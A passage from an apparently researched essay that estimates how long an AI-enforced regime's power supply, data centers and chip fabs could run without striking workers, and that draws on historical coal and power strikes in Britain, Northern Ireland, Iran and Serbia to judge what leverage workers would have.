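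In Una's experience, staff at a coal plant have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, so without them many plants would probably shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Combined-cycle gas plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, might last a day or two. Simpler gas turbines need less attention, and Una once worked at a plant where they ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. Nuclear plants might last a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants days or weeks.

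The grid would probably fail before many of these plants did, because dispatchers would no longer be balancing it. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, the grid's alternating current slowed from its normal 60 cycles a second to below 59.4 before operators could disconnect enough customers, as Crump describes in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (2022). In August 2003, a blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, blames human errors as well as technical faults, so having people in charge does not always protect a grid. But staff also kept an isolated part of the grid in western New York running, and later used it to restart the rest. Una guessed that with nobody at work, most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours.

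That guess dates from a time when coal supplied half of American electricity, and control software has improved since. A regime that could police a country with AI could presumably also use AI to respond to alarms and balance the grid, which might add days or weeks. The regime would still need people or machines to push coal onto the conveyor and replace burnt-out relays.

A regime with some warning could keep the power on longer. In Una's second scenario, operators split the grid into islands, cut off areas they can't supply, and disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily. Fuel then becomes the limit. Una thought coal plants had 45 to 60 days' worth on hand, but American plants now hold about twice that. The US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) puts stocks in September 2026 at 114 days for plants that burn bituminous coal and 111 days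 for those that burn subbituminous, a grade with less energy. Stocks range from 70 days at subbituminous plants in the South to 311 at bituminous plants in the West. All these figures assume a normal rate of burning, so a regime that cut off homes and shops could make the coal last longer. Miners would therefore need nearly four months to stop the coal plants, which control-room operators could do in a day.

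Nuclear plants typically run for about 500 days between refuelings. Gas plants usually store little or no fuel on site, and the experts Una asked expected most pipelines to hold pressure for only one to three days without staff. A campus that runs on its own gas plant, like the one under construction in Shackelford County, therefore has one of the shortest fuel reserves. Solar farms need no fuel, but most synchronize with the grid and switch off when it fails. A small site with its own panels, batteries and controls could run until something broke.

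Restarting a grid after a blackout also takes people. Britain's grid operator has to be able to restore 60 percent of power within 24 hours and all of it within five days, and NESO's *What is restoration?* describes this as a gradual process that requires coordination across the whole system. A regime might wait several more days for its electricity even if it gave in to the workers, and if it refused, it would have to attempt the restart with whatever replacements it could find.

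### Backup generators

Most data centers rely on diesel generators during a blackout, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). The trade magazine Mission Critical reports that the institute's standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* puts the usual supply at about 48 hours and calculates that a 500-megawatt site would burn almost 900,000 gallons a day. The company sells gas-powered alternatives, so it has a reason to make diesel look impractical, but refueling on that scale would clearly require many tanker drivers.

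A regime would have more time if it switched off most of its servers. Enforcement might need only a small share of a large campus, since much of the rest would be training new models or serving ordinary customers. Fuel that would last 48 hours at full load would last 40 days at 5 percent, if the generators and cooling pumps kept working. After a blackout, a regime might have from half a day to more than a month, depending on how much computing it could do without.

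### Servers and AI chips

Meta has published some of the most detailed figures on how often AI hardware fails. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while the company trained a language model on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Meta attributed 78 percent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs to a server, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8, so the later run's rate was roughly 40 percent lower.

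Hardware faults would disrupt a regime less than these numbers suggest. In training, thousands of GPUs usually work in lockstep, so one fault can halt them all. But surveillance would mostly mean running trained models, where each server or small group of servers works separately and a fault stops only that group.

Many interruptions also leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites two production reports. In one, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of the failures in 19 training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In the other, which covered 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73 percent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a ByteDance system on 9,600 GPUs detected more than 38,000 explicit failures in three months, about four per GPU, yet spent 97 percent of its time training.

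Software can handle much of the recovery. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days. For ten of them, the standard remedy was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, none of which necessarily requires anyone in the building. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours when staff restarted jobs by hand, but only a third of the retry sequences succeeded. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job, so a regime could avoid many problems by switching off its worst machines.

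The remaining faults do need technicians. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many of the failures required repair by the vendor. On a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips that *SIGMA* (2025) describes, automation cut the average time to return a server to use from 55 hours to about five, but repairs still had to wait for an outside servicing schedule. Continual maintenance also holds down published failure rates. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes cutting a cluster's failure rate from 2 percent a day to 0.1 percent by tracking down recurring faults. If such work stopped, the rate might rise again.

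Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, over 855 days. Each GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time, but some errors required a manual reset or reboot. One memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring closely enough to reset the GPU. The researchers estimate that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cope with failures. A regime that kept more than that could run longer without repairs.

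### A data center with nobody inside

Microsoft has tested running servers that technicians can't reach. In 2018 its Project Natick team filled a steel cylinder with 864 servers and dry nitrogen, sealed it, and left it on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands for two years. Microsoft reported that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. The trade site All About Industries, which gives the total as 855 servers, reports that six of them (0.7 percent) failed in 25 months, against eight of 135 (5.9 percent) in a comparison group on land. With only 14 failures, the true ratio could be well above or below eight, but so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

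The team suspected that the servers lasted longer because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because no one was there to jostle them. If so, a walkout might prevent a few failures at first. But people on shore still supplied the power and monitored the equipment, and these servers ran much cooler than today's AI machines.

Microsoft has since ended the project. Its head of cloud operations, Noelle Walsh, said it had worked but she was not building undersea data centers anywhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*. A company that can hire technicians has little reason to give up the ability to repair and upgrade its servers, but a regime that distrusted its technicians might accept a few failed servers to avoid needing anyone inside for years.

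### How fast a fleet would shrink

Suppose that nobody repairs or replaces anything and the fleet loses chips at a constant yearly rate *r*. After *t* years, the share still working is:

**Surviving share = e^(−rt)**

At a failure rate of 0.09 per year, 91 percent of the chips survive the first year and 64 percent survive five years. The fleet falls to a tenth of its size in about 26 years. At a rate of 0.30, 74 percent survive the first year and 22 percent survive five, and the fleet falls to a tenth in about eight years.

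The Llama 3 run would give roughly the lower rate if every fault that Meta traced to a GPU or its memory had destroyed the chip. Counting the later Meta run the same way gives only 3 to 5 percent a year. The higher rate comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI. That rate is based on data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. According to *GATE*, Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing.

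That average is hard to reconcile with other analyses of the same machine. At a constant rate, an average life of 2.8 years would leave only 12 percent of GPUs working after six years. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs in Titan's older batch, or 22 percent in nearly seven years. Operators removed some of the others early, so that percentage understates how many would have failed. But *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, which suggests a loss of about 4 percent a year, or somewhat more for the older batch alone. A yearly rate of 0.30 therefore looks too high for Titan's chips, though it may be reasonable for whole servers without maintenance. IBM's 2 to 5 percent a month corresponds to yearly rates of about 0.24 to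 0.60.

The popular claim that AI chips last three years at most has an even weaker basis. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google employee, and notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips at full use. Fortune (2026) also gives a figure of about three years, but for how long the hardware stays profitable. A regime that used its chips to stay in power could keep them long after a company would have scrapped them.

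The table shows how long a fleet would take to shrink to various sizes.

| Yearly loss rate | Basis | Half left | A tenth left | A hundredth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Titan failures per GPU-year | 17 years | 58 years | 115 years |
| 0.09 | GPU faults in the Llama 3 run | 8 years | 26 years | 51 years |
| 0.30 | *GATE* | 2.3 years | 8 years | 15 years |
| 0.60 | Top of IBM's range | 1.2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

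The longer times are extrapolations rather than forecasts, because they assume a constant failure rate and hardware does not fail at a constant rate. Failures on Titan peaked at around three and a half years. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) analyzed 504,624 hard drives and found that the risk of failure fell early in a drive's life and rose again as it aged. Only 2 percent of the operating time in the data came from drives more than eight years old, and models that made similar three-year forecasts differed by as much as 18 percentage points on how many drives would survive for fifteen years. Modern AI chips are too new for anyone to have comparable records.

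The formula also treats each chip's failure as independent of the others. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) describes how up to 32 of Titan's GPUs shared cooling, power and network equipment. *SSH-Net* (2026) shows that GPUs in the top cages were less likely to survive than GPUs in the bottom ones. Cold air entered from below, so heat is the likely reason. If the cooling had failed completely, even the healthy GPUs in the cage would have had to shut down.

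Delta's record suggests that shared equipment would stop a site long before its chips wore out. Of the eight outages that affected the whole machine, networks caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado one. GPU errors caused none. Excluding maintenance, the machine had an outage about every 142 days. If each of these had required someone on site, an abandoned data center with the same record would have had an 8 percent chance of running for a year. A regime with ten such sites, each failing independently, would have had a 55 percent chance that at least one was still running after a year.

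A regime that tracked phones and faces but assigned an AI to watch only a few suspects could probably keep order with a small part of a national computing fleet, perhaps one site in ten. If the regime relied on a separate AI watcher for each citizen, losing even 10 percent of the fleet would leave some citizens unwatched. Without repairs, a fleet would lose that much in about two months at the highest failure rate in the table and in 14 months at a rate of 0.09.

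### Chip factories

A fab tolerates much less neglect than a data center. *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (Singal, 2026) explains that a stoppage partway through production often ruins a wafer. Waiting between steps can also ruin it. Air oxidizes freshly cleaned surfaces and light-sensitive coatings deteriorate, so fabs limit how long a wafer may sit in certain queues. People also still perform some of the quality checks, and production can't continue without those checks.

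Even short power cuts are expensive. In March 2018, a 30-minute power failure at Samsung's fab in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, damaged up to 60,000 wafers, or 11 percent of the company's flash memory output for the month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Power Outage Kills 3.5% Of Global Flash For March*. TechPowerUp puts the loss from a half-hour outage that year at $43 million. Samsung needed two or three days to restore production after a power cut at its Hwaseong fab at the end of 2019, according to AnandTech's *Samsung’s Fab in Hwaseong Suffers Power Outage*. Its Austin fab stayed offline for nearly a month after a winter storm cut the power in Texas in 2021.

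Contamination can cost even more. In 2019 a bad batch of light-sensitive chemicals reduced TSMC's quarterly revenue by about $550 million, Singal reports. Trouble at a supplier can also stop a fab. TSMC's Arizona fab has its own generators, but it reportedly halted for several hours when its gas supplier, Linde, lost power, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*. Some outages affect fabs only slightly, such as the one described in Tom's Hardware's *Northern Taiwan power outage causes small impact on Micron and Nanya fabs*.

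Managers can limit the damage if they know a stoppage is coming. Before a planned strike in May 2026, Samsung began a warm-down, in which a fab gradually cools its equipment or lowers its operating rate (TrendForce, *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14*, 2026). The company reportedly fed about 30 percent fewer new wafers into some lines and tried to move wafers already in process to a stable stage (Financial News, South Korea, 2026). Announcing a strike date therefore lets the fab save some wafers, but it also reduces production before the strike begins.

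Restarting takes longer at more advanced fabs. Danish Faruqui, a consultant whom Singal interviewed, estimates that after a seven-day strike, a fab making 28-nanometer chips, an older type, could need two weeks to return to full production. A fab making 3-nanometer chips could need four to six weeks, because staff have to check the tools and run test wafers through them. Even in normal operation, residue builds up inside etching and deposition chambers, and technicians typically have to clean them every few weeks. Without technicians, a fab that still had power and materials would soon be making defective chips or none at all.

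Customers would notice quickly, because global stocks of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, cover only four to six weeks of demand, according to TrendForce. The regime's existing servers would keep running, however, and when it needed new ones would depend on how fast they failed. If the regime required half of its computing, it could last just over a year without new servers at the worst failure rate in the table, or eight years at a rate of 0.09.

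### Which stoppage would bite first

The ranking below assumes today's level of automation and a regime that already has the computing it needs. The times in the last column are counted from the day work stops.

| Who stops work | When the equipment or supply fails | When the regime runs short of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatchers and power station operators | Hours to a few days | Within days at full load, or more than a month if generators run a small share of the servers |
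| Gas pipeline staff | One to three days | Much the same, where computing depends on gas |
| Coal miners and train crews | Nearly four months on average | About four months, where computing depends on coal |
| Nuclear fuel workers | Up to about 500 days | Up to about 500 days, where computing depends on nuclear power |
| Data center technicians | A few servers at a time, and perhaps a whole site within months | Months if it needs nearly all its servers, years if it needs a tenth |
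| Fab workers | Hours to weeks | One to several years, or decades if few chips fail |

In the earlier example of a thousand gas and generator workers, the regime had two weeks of reserve. That is longer than Una would expect an empty gas plant to last, but reasonable if managers stayed at their posts. Fab workers are in a much weaker position because they would have to refuse work for years, which few people could do. They would have more leverage over a regime that was still expanding its computing or trying to keep up with a rival, since the loss of new chips would hurt it within months.

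A power strike could also increase the leverage of fab and data center workers. It would spoil wafers in any fab without enough backup power, and some servers that lost power suddenly would need a technician before they worked again.

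## Coal and power strikes that made governments yield

Strikes in coal, oil and electricity have forced several governments to make large concessions or leave office. Those governments relied on human police and soldiers, and some also had to win elections. To judge what their defeats imply for an AI-enforced regime, it helps to separate the effects of losing energy supplies from those of losing voters, control of the streets or the army's support.

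| Strike | Strikers | Energy lost | How long the government held out | What the strikers won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal miners, 1972 | 280,000 | 35 percent of the electricity supply | Just under six weeks | A raise of about 22 percent |
| British coal miners, 1973–74 | About 250,000 | Officials expected coal deliveries to power stations to halve | Fifteen weeks, from the overtime ban to the election | An election, then a raise from the next government |
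| Ulster Workers' Council, May 1974 | No reliable count | About two-thirds of electricity generation | Two weeks | The end of the power-sharing government |
| Iranian oil workers, 1978–79 | More than 30,000 | About three-quarters of oil output, and later all exports | About three months | The departure of the shah |
| Kolubara miners, Serbia, 2000 | About 7,500 | Coal for about half of Serbia's electricity | One week | The president's resignation |

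### Britain in 1972

In autumn 1971, Britain's National Union of Mineworkers asked for raises of 35 to 47 percent. Edward Heath's Conservative government was trying to bring down inflation and wanted to hold the miners to about 7 percent. The union's 280,000 members went on strike on January 9, 1972.

Ministers thought they would win the strike. Government files cited in *The 1972 Miners' Strike* (Phillips, 2006) show that they had little worry about the electricity supply, although coal produced three-quarters of it. At a meeting on January 13, officials said that pickets at power stations would achieve little because most of the coal was already inside.

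A coal power station also needs oil to light the boilers and diesel for the machines that move the coal. *National Coal Strike 1972* (Taylor) describes how the pickets stopped the movement of coal and then concentrated on keeping these other supplies out. Train drivers and truckers refused to carry coal, so the miners needed only a few pickets at the mines and could send the rest to the power stations. By February 14 the electricity board had 8 million tons of coal but could use only 2.6 million, enough for about ten days, according to *Governing in Hard Times* (Hughes, 2012), a history of the miners' disputes based largely on Cabinet papers.

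A coal stockpile can run out of use sooner than its size suggests. American power plants hold nearly four months' worth of coal, but they could burn it all only if somebody kept repairing the machinery and delivering the other supplies they need in smaller amounts. The miners also refused to work overtime from November 1, before the strike began, which limited how much coal anyone could stockpile.

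The government then wasted some of its coal by delaying a state of emergency. Without one, the electricity board could not legally ration power just to save fuel. Ministers argued for almost two weeks about whether to declare it. They worried that a declaration would encourage the miners and provoke the electricity workers, who had their own pay claim. The electricity workers settled for 7.8 percent on February 7, and the emergency took effect on February 10.

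By February 14, employers had laid off 800,000 people, and medium-sized firms could use electricity only three days a week. The industry secretary, John Davies, told Parliament that in two weeks the country would be able to generate only 20 to 25 percent of its normal load. Officials were not sure they could keep hospitals supplied.

The armed forces had a plan to move the coal with more than 5,000 servicemen, but too few of them had licenses to drive heavy trucks. A smaller operation would have delivered lighting oil to key power stations. The police warned that people could die in clashes. On February 18 the military told commanders by telegram that the larger operation might have to be running within 48 hours. But the Cabinet knew that even if servicemen moved the coal, it would last only a few weeks, after which the government would still need the miners.

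By then Heath had asked a judge, Lord Wilberforce, to lead an inquiry into the miners' pay. Wilberforce recommended a raise of about 22 percent. The union's leaders rejected that offer, won an extra week's holiday and other benefits, and settled in the early hours of February 19.

Planned power cuts began 32 days into the strike, and the government gave in nine days later. It had already suffered some harm, but it conceded mostly to avoid the much greater harm it expected by the end of the month. A regime that could see its computers were about to lose power might also concede early. But Heath's concession was a small loss compared with losing office. It added about £117 million to the cost of coal, according to figures from The Economist that Phillips cites.

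### The crowd at the gates

The most famous event of the strike was the closure of a depot at Saltley, in Birmingham, that supplied industry with coke, a fuel made from coal. On February 10 so many miners and local engineering workers gathered there that the police shut the gates. Phillips puts the crowd at 7,000 and Hughes at about 15,000. The labor historian John Saville (1985) wrote that Saltley effectively determined the outcome of the strike.

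Phillips and Hughes both doubt this, and the timing supports them, since ministers had decided on an inquiry the evening before the gates closed. Power stations also could not burn coke. Saltley did shake the Cabinet's confidence in the police. Margaret Thatcher, then a Cabinet member, remembered the episode when she later set out to reduce the unions' power.

The police did better at Longannet, a power station then producing around half of southern Scotland's electricity. On February 14, about 400 officers held back 2,000 pickets, and employees drove in for the morning shift. Keeping the station open took a tenth of all Scottish police resources, and the chief constable asked whether the government could justify that for long.

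An AI-enforced regime with enough drones might clear a crowd like the one at Longannet much more easily. But the police there only had to open the road, because the station's staff wanted to go to work. Drones could not have produced electricity if the staff had stayed at home. Workers facing such a regime would have more leverage if the operators themselves refused to work than if crowds picketed the plant.

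Public opinion also helped the miners, though it might not help workers under a dictatorship in the same way. In a poll for the Conservative Party on February 14, 66 percent of people said the miners were justified in striking for higher wages, up from 54 percent two weeks earlier, before the worst of the power cuts. The government had to face those voters, so it could not easily treat the strikers as enemies.

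### What soldiers could not do

After its defeat, the government secretly reviewed how it might survive another strike. Some politicians wanted a corps of civilian volunteers or soldiers trained to take over essential jobs. Frank Armstrong, one of the two officials who led the review, doubted this would work. He adapted a remark associated with Napoleon, writing that "you can do everything with bayonets except work power stations."

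The review, completed in January 1973, concluded that soldiers could learn to drive large trucks, and ministers agreed to train them. But it found that modern power stations were too complex for troops to make much difference. It also concluded that a strike in the electricity industry would do more damage than any likely combination of other strikes, short of a general strike. The government had been buying mobile generators, but they could supply only 0.1 percent of the country's normal generating capacity.

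British officials therefore expected the replacement time for power station staff to be much longer than the reserve time. This is some of the best evidence that operators of complicated equipment can have leverage over a state with a large and obedient army. But it is more than fifty years old, and the officials were comparing the operators with soldiers and volunteers. A regime today could give its substitutes far better automatic controls and step-by-step guidance from AI.

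Electricity workers had the most power to stop the country but made little use of it. Their industrial action in December 1970 cut the supply by 25 percent, yet in 1972 they accepted a 7.8 percent pay rise. The miners, who needed weeks to have the same effect, held out for nearly three times as much. This fits Silver's warning that workers do not necessarily use the power they have. The miners had watched their industry shrink and their wages fall behind, and many felt they had less to lose.

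### The three-day week

The miners were in an even stronger position for their next dispute with the government. In October 1973 war in the Middle East threatened Britain's oil supply, which made coal more valuable. Heath had also put his limits on pay into law, which made it harder for him to compromise. On November 12 the miners again stopped working overtime. Power engineers were restricting their work too, and in December train drivers began a work-to-rule.

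This time the government acted early. It declared an emergency the next day, when power stations held a record 19.1 million tons of coal. A month later they had 15.5 million, and officials expected the combined disputes to halve coal deliveries to the stations. Heath announced that from January 1 most firms would have electricity on only three days a week. Ministers wanted to cut electricity use by a fifth.

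The economy coped better than officials feared. A later study of 120 companies found that those on the three-day week produced about 83 percent of their normal weekly output, and GDP fell by 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 1974. Mild weather and the public's willingness to save electricity also helped. The power engineers settled in early January, within the legal limit on pay.

The coal position was worse than it looked, however. One Treasury official dismissed 6 million tons of the stock as useless because it was old, of doubtful quality and hard to move. In late January officials calculated that when a full strike began on February 11, they would have enough coal for five and a half weeks of electricity. One of them reported that there seemed little hope of doing anything to "lengthen the endurance of the country beyond that of the miners." He thought the miners could hold out longer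 than the government's reserves would last.

The Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, offered Heath an apparent way out. It would treat the miners as a special case, so that other unions would not cite the miners' raise in their own pay claims. Ministers refused because the federation could not guarantee that its members would comply. The government could probably have afforded the miners' raise, but it feared having to give other workers similar raises.

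Heath called an election for February 28 and asked the public who governed Britain. His party won slightly more votes than Labour but fewer seats. The new Labour government settled with the miners within days, on terms well above Heath's limit.

The miners brought on the election, but voters removed Heath from office, and they did so before the power ran out. Two days before the vote, officials had estimated that electricity and steel supplies would last until about the beginning of April, roughly another month. A regime that held no elections could have used that month to ration more harshly, arrest the union's leaders or look for other fuel.

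The Conservatives prepared more thoroughly for the next confrontation. By March 1983 Thatcher, now prime minister, knew the electricity board had made good progress in secretly converting coal-fired stations to oil, as Jones reports in *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat*. Her government defeated the miners' strike of 1984–85.

### Northern Ireland in May 1974

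The strike that did the most damage to an electricity supply in the shortest time took place in Northern Ireland. Since January 1, 1974, Protestant unionists and Catholic nationalists had governed the province in an elected power-sharing Executive under British authority. Many Protestants opposed this and objected even more to a planned Council of Ireland that would link the province with the Irish Republic. A new group, the Ulster Workers' Council, announced a general strike to bring the arrangement down.

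The strike put pressure on the authorities almost at once. Four-hour power cuts began at 7am on the first day, May 15, and several large factories had closed by lunchtime for lack of electricity, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. The key site was the Ballylumford power station, which had a mainly Protestant workforce and supplied Belfast and most of the east of the province.

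Much of the strike was not voluntary. Many people went to work as usual on the first morning. *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, Melaugh's day-by-day chronology, records that strikers blocked roads with hijacked vehicles and that intimidation greatly reduced the number of people who got to work. Armed loyalist groups helped enforce the stoppage. During those two weeks, loyalist paramilitaries killed 39 civilians, 33 of them with car bombs in Dublin and Monaghan, in the Irish Republic. Nobody can say how many people would have stayed at home by choice.

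By cutting the electricity supply, the strikers could stop the work of people they had neither persuaded nor intimidated. *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a May 19 news report in Papers Past, said that power workers were supplying only about half the electricity the province needed. By the next day, generation had fallen to about a third of normal. Factories in Catholic towns also had to stop, even though loyalist gangs had little presence there.

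On May 18 members of the Executive learned that the army could not run the power stations on its own. According to unconfirmed press reports in Papers Past, 300 specialist army engineers had flown in from West Germany, but the authorities never used soldiers to replace the staff. Power station managers and technicians mostly opposed the strike, and about 40 percent of the staff at Coolkeeragh, a station near Derry, were still reporting for work. But John Hume, the minister responsible for electricity, had heard that if they were allowed to work, the Ballylumford station would shut down completely, according to Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*. The strikers could therefore use their control of one station to keep staff at another from working.

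The strikers were careful not to cut off everything. They made a deal with the electricity service that kept the Ballylumford power station running at a reduced level, published lists of essential services, and issued permits for fuel. Hospitals and farms could keep going, which probably made the strike easier for Protestants to support, and the strikers could still threaten a total blackout. Workers serving an AI-enforced regime might similarly want to keep homes supplied while cutting off the regime's computers. They could do this only if the homes and computers were on separate circuits and the regime could not redirect the power.

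The British army finally took over 21 gas stations on May 27. According to *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), an account by the British socialist group Workers' Liberty, less fuel moved in the first few hours than under the strikers' scheme. The Ulster Workers' Council replied that the army would now have to provide every essential service, including bread and milk, and that Ballylumford would close at midnight. The next day the Executive's leader, Brian Faulkner, asked the British minister for Northern Ireland to meet the strikers. The minister refused, Faulkner and his unionist colleagues resigned, and the Executive collapsed.

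The Executive surrendered power after two weeks, whereas the rulers in the earlier numerical example would endure almost any strike to keep it. The Executive seems to have yielded mainly because it did not control its own defense. The British government commanded the army and was reluctant to risk fighting a large part of the Protestant population. It also had much less to lose than Faulkner did, because it could let the Executive fall and govern the province directly from London. Ulster University's conflict archive, CAIN, attributes the strikers' success to Protestant alienation, their support in power generation and fuel distribution, and a "shambolic" British response.

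An AI-enforced regime that commanded its own drones would have strong reason to fight harder than the governments that yielded to coal and power strikes. The comparison fits better if a foreign power or a technology company supplied the regime's AI and weapons. A strike might then succeed by convincing the supplier that the regime was no longer worth defending.

### Rulers whose soldiers stood aside

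Unlike Heath and the Executive, the shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was a dictator with a large army and a feared secret police. Mass protests against him were already under way when more than 30,000 oil workers joined a wave of strikes in the autumn of 1978. Within weeks they had cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. They asked for better pay and for political changes such as the release of prisoners.

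In November the shah appointed a military government. Troops occupied oil installations, the authorities arrested strike leaders, and production partly recovered. Force could get some of the workers back for a while, even in a skilled industry, but they walked out again in December. By the end of the month Iran had stopped exporting oil and was short of fuel at home. The opposition arranged for the strikers to produce enough for domestic use, so the public suffered less while the state still lost its main source of income.

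The shah left the country on January 16, 1979, and his last government fell on February 11, when the army declared itself neutral. The oil strike cost the regime its revenue and showed that it could no longer run the country. But civil servants, bank employees and shopkeepers were also on strike, millions of people had marched, and soldiers were deserting, so nobody can isolate how much the oil workers contributed. The victory did little for their freedom, because the Islamic Republic that replaced the shah suppressed their independent councils within a few years.

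A regime with automated forces would have no deserters, and it might depend less on income from abroad if it already had its chips and power plants. But it could have as much trouble as the shah did keeping skilled people at work.

The miners at Kolubara, south of Belgrade, won faster and with far fewer people. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, had lost an election on September 24, 2000, and refused to concede. On September 29, about 7,500 miners stopped work at the complex, which supplied the coal for about half of Serbia's electricity, and demanded that he accept the result. Power cuts began within days.

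Milošević sent the head of the army to talk to the miners and then sent the police to take the mine. Thousands of people from nearby towns pushed through the police lines to support the strikers, and the police did not open fire. The next day, October 5, huge crowds stormed the parliament in Belgrade. Most of the security forces again held back, and on October 6 Milošević conceded defeat.

The week-long strike was probably too short for the loss of coal to bring down the government by itself. But it gave the opposition a place to gather and forced the police to show publicly whether they would still use violence for Milošević. After the police backed down at the mine, people in Belgrade had more reason to expect them to back down again. If the police had been drones that followed orders, the crowd might never have reached the miners. The strike would then have depended on whether 7,500 strikers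 could hold out, surrounded, until the power stations ran out of coal.

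## Energy strikes that governments defeated

A government that expects an energy strike can stockpile fuel, arrange replacements for the strikers, and wear them down with dismissals and arrests. Governments in Britain, Venezuela, Belarus and Myanmar have outlasted strikers this way, though the strikes hurt some of them much more than others.

### Britain in 1984–85

In 1977, two years before Margaret Thatcher became prime minister, a Conservative committee under the MP Nicholas Ridley wrote a confidential annex on how to withstand strikes. The Economist obtained it the following year. According to the magazine's summary, which Saville quotes, the committee wanted power stations to hold as much coal as possible and be able to burn oil as well, and it wanted trucking firms to recruit non-union drivers. It also proposed cutting off strikers' money.

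In *A War of Position?*, Vinen (2019) found little sign in the government's files that ministers consulted the annex once they were in office. Many people have read it as the plan for the government's victory because the government later did much of what it suggested. Ridley had suggested buying off powerful groups of workers and picking a fight in an industry where the government could win, which he did not think included coal. When miners began to walk out over pit closures in February 1981, coal stocks would not have lasted long, and the government gave way within a week.

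Officials spent the next three years preparing. One idea was to recruit railway hobbyists to drive coal trains. The coal stockpile mattered more, and at first ministers meant it to deter a strike. One official thought it worth exaggerating its size. Workers under a regime that controlled all published information would find it hard to tell a real reserve from an invented one.

Power stations held a record 34 million metric tons of coal in October 1983 and still had 23 million when the miners' strike began in March 1984. David Metz, then a civil servant in the Department of Energy, gives these figures in History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost* and calculates that the coal would have lasted about six months if the stations burned as little as possible. But rationing would have had to start well before then, and everyone could have watched the stocks shrink. The government would therefore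 have been in a strong position for only about three months, while the most determined miners held out for almost a year.

Oil made up part of the difference. The electricity board brought back stations it had built when oil was cheap, and from April to December 1984 oil supplied 44 percent of the country's public electricity, according to Hansard (1985), the record of Parliament. Miners who kept working made up the rest. The union held no national ballot, and in a local vote 73 percent of Nottinghamshire's miners opposed a strike. At the end of March, about 60 of the 170 pits were still producing some coal. Coal deliveries to the electricity board rose from 300,000 tons a week in early April to 650,000 in September.

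Those deliveries made the government's coal reserves last much longer. Power station stocks had fallen to 15.5 million tons by the end of August, a drop of about 300,000 tons a week (Hansard, 1984). If deliveries averaged 450,000 tons a week, the stations were burning roughly 750,000. At that rate, the original 23 million tons would have lasted about seven months without deliveries and nearly a year and a half with them, though higher winter demand would have shortened both times.

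Moving the coal required police at the pit gates. On March 14 Thatcher pressed the home secretary to keep the entrances open, which her private secretary later called probably the key moment of the dispute. Planners had not foreseen the need for police there because they expected every miner to obey a strike call. Police made more than 11,000 arrests during the strike.

The strikers also ran short of money. The government cut benefits for their families on the assumption that the union paid each striker £15 a week, which it did not. Working miners had sued the union over the missing ballot, and in October, after the union refused to pay a fine in that case, a court ordered the seizure of its assets. By the end of February 1985 more than half of the union's members were at work, and on March 3 its delegates voted to go back without a settlement.

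None of this would have helped if the power stations' own staff had walked out. Before the strike, the government had been generous to electricians, railway workers and steelworkers, partly to keep them from joining the miners. Jones reports in *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike* that leaders of the power unions privately told the electricity board's chairman they feared that a victory for the miners' left-wing leaders would weaken their own position. The board could therefore ask its staff for unusual help, such as taking parts from a station in a strike-bound area to restart oil-fired stations elsewhere. An AI-enforced regime could likewise pay its power station operators well while it fought the people who supplied their fuel.

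The government still came close to losing. It secretly prepared for power cuts in August and September, as Jones also found, and it was alarmed when dockers and pit supervisors seemed likely to strike. Thatcher's private secretary wrote afterward of "how near, on occasions, the Government came to disaster." Metz thinks the miners would have won if they had all gone on strike, especially if they had started in the autumn. Three years of preparation allowed the government to hold out for about six months, and it lasted the rest of the strike because of a split among the miners that it had not expected.

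### Venezuela in 2002–03

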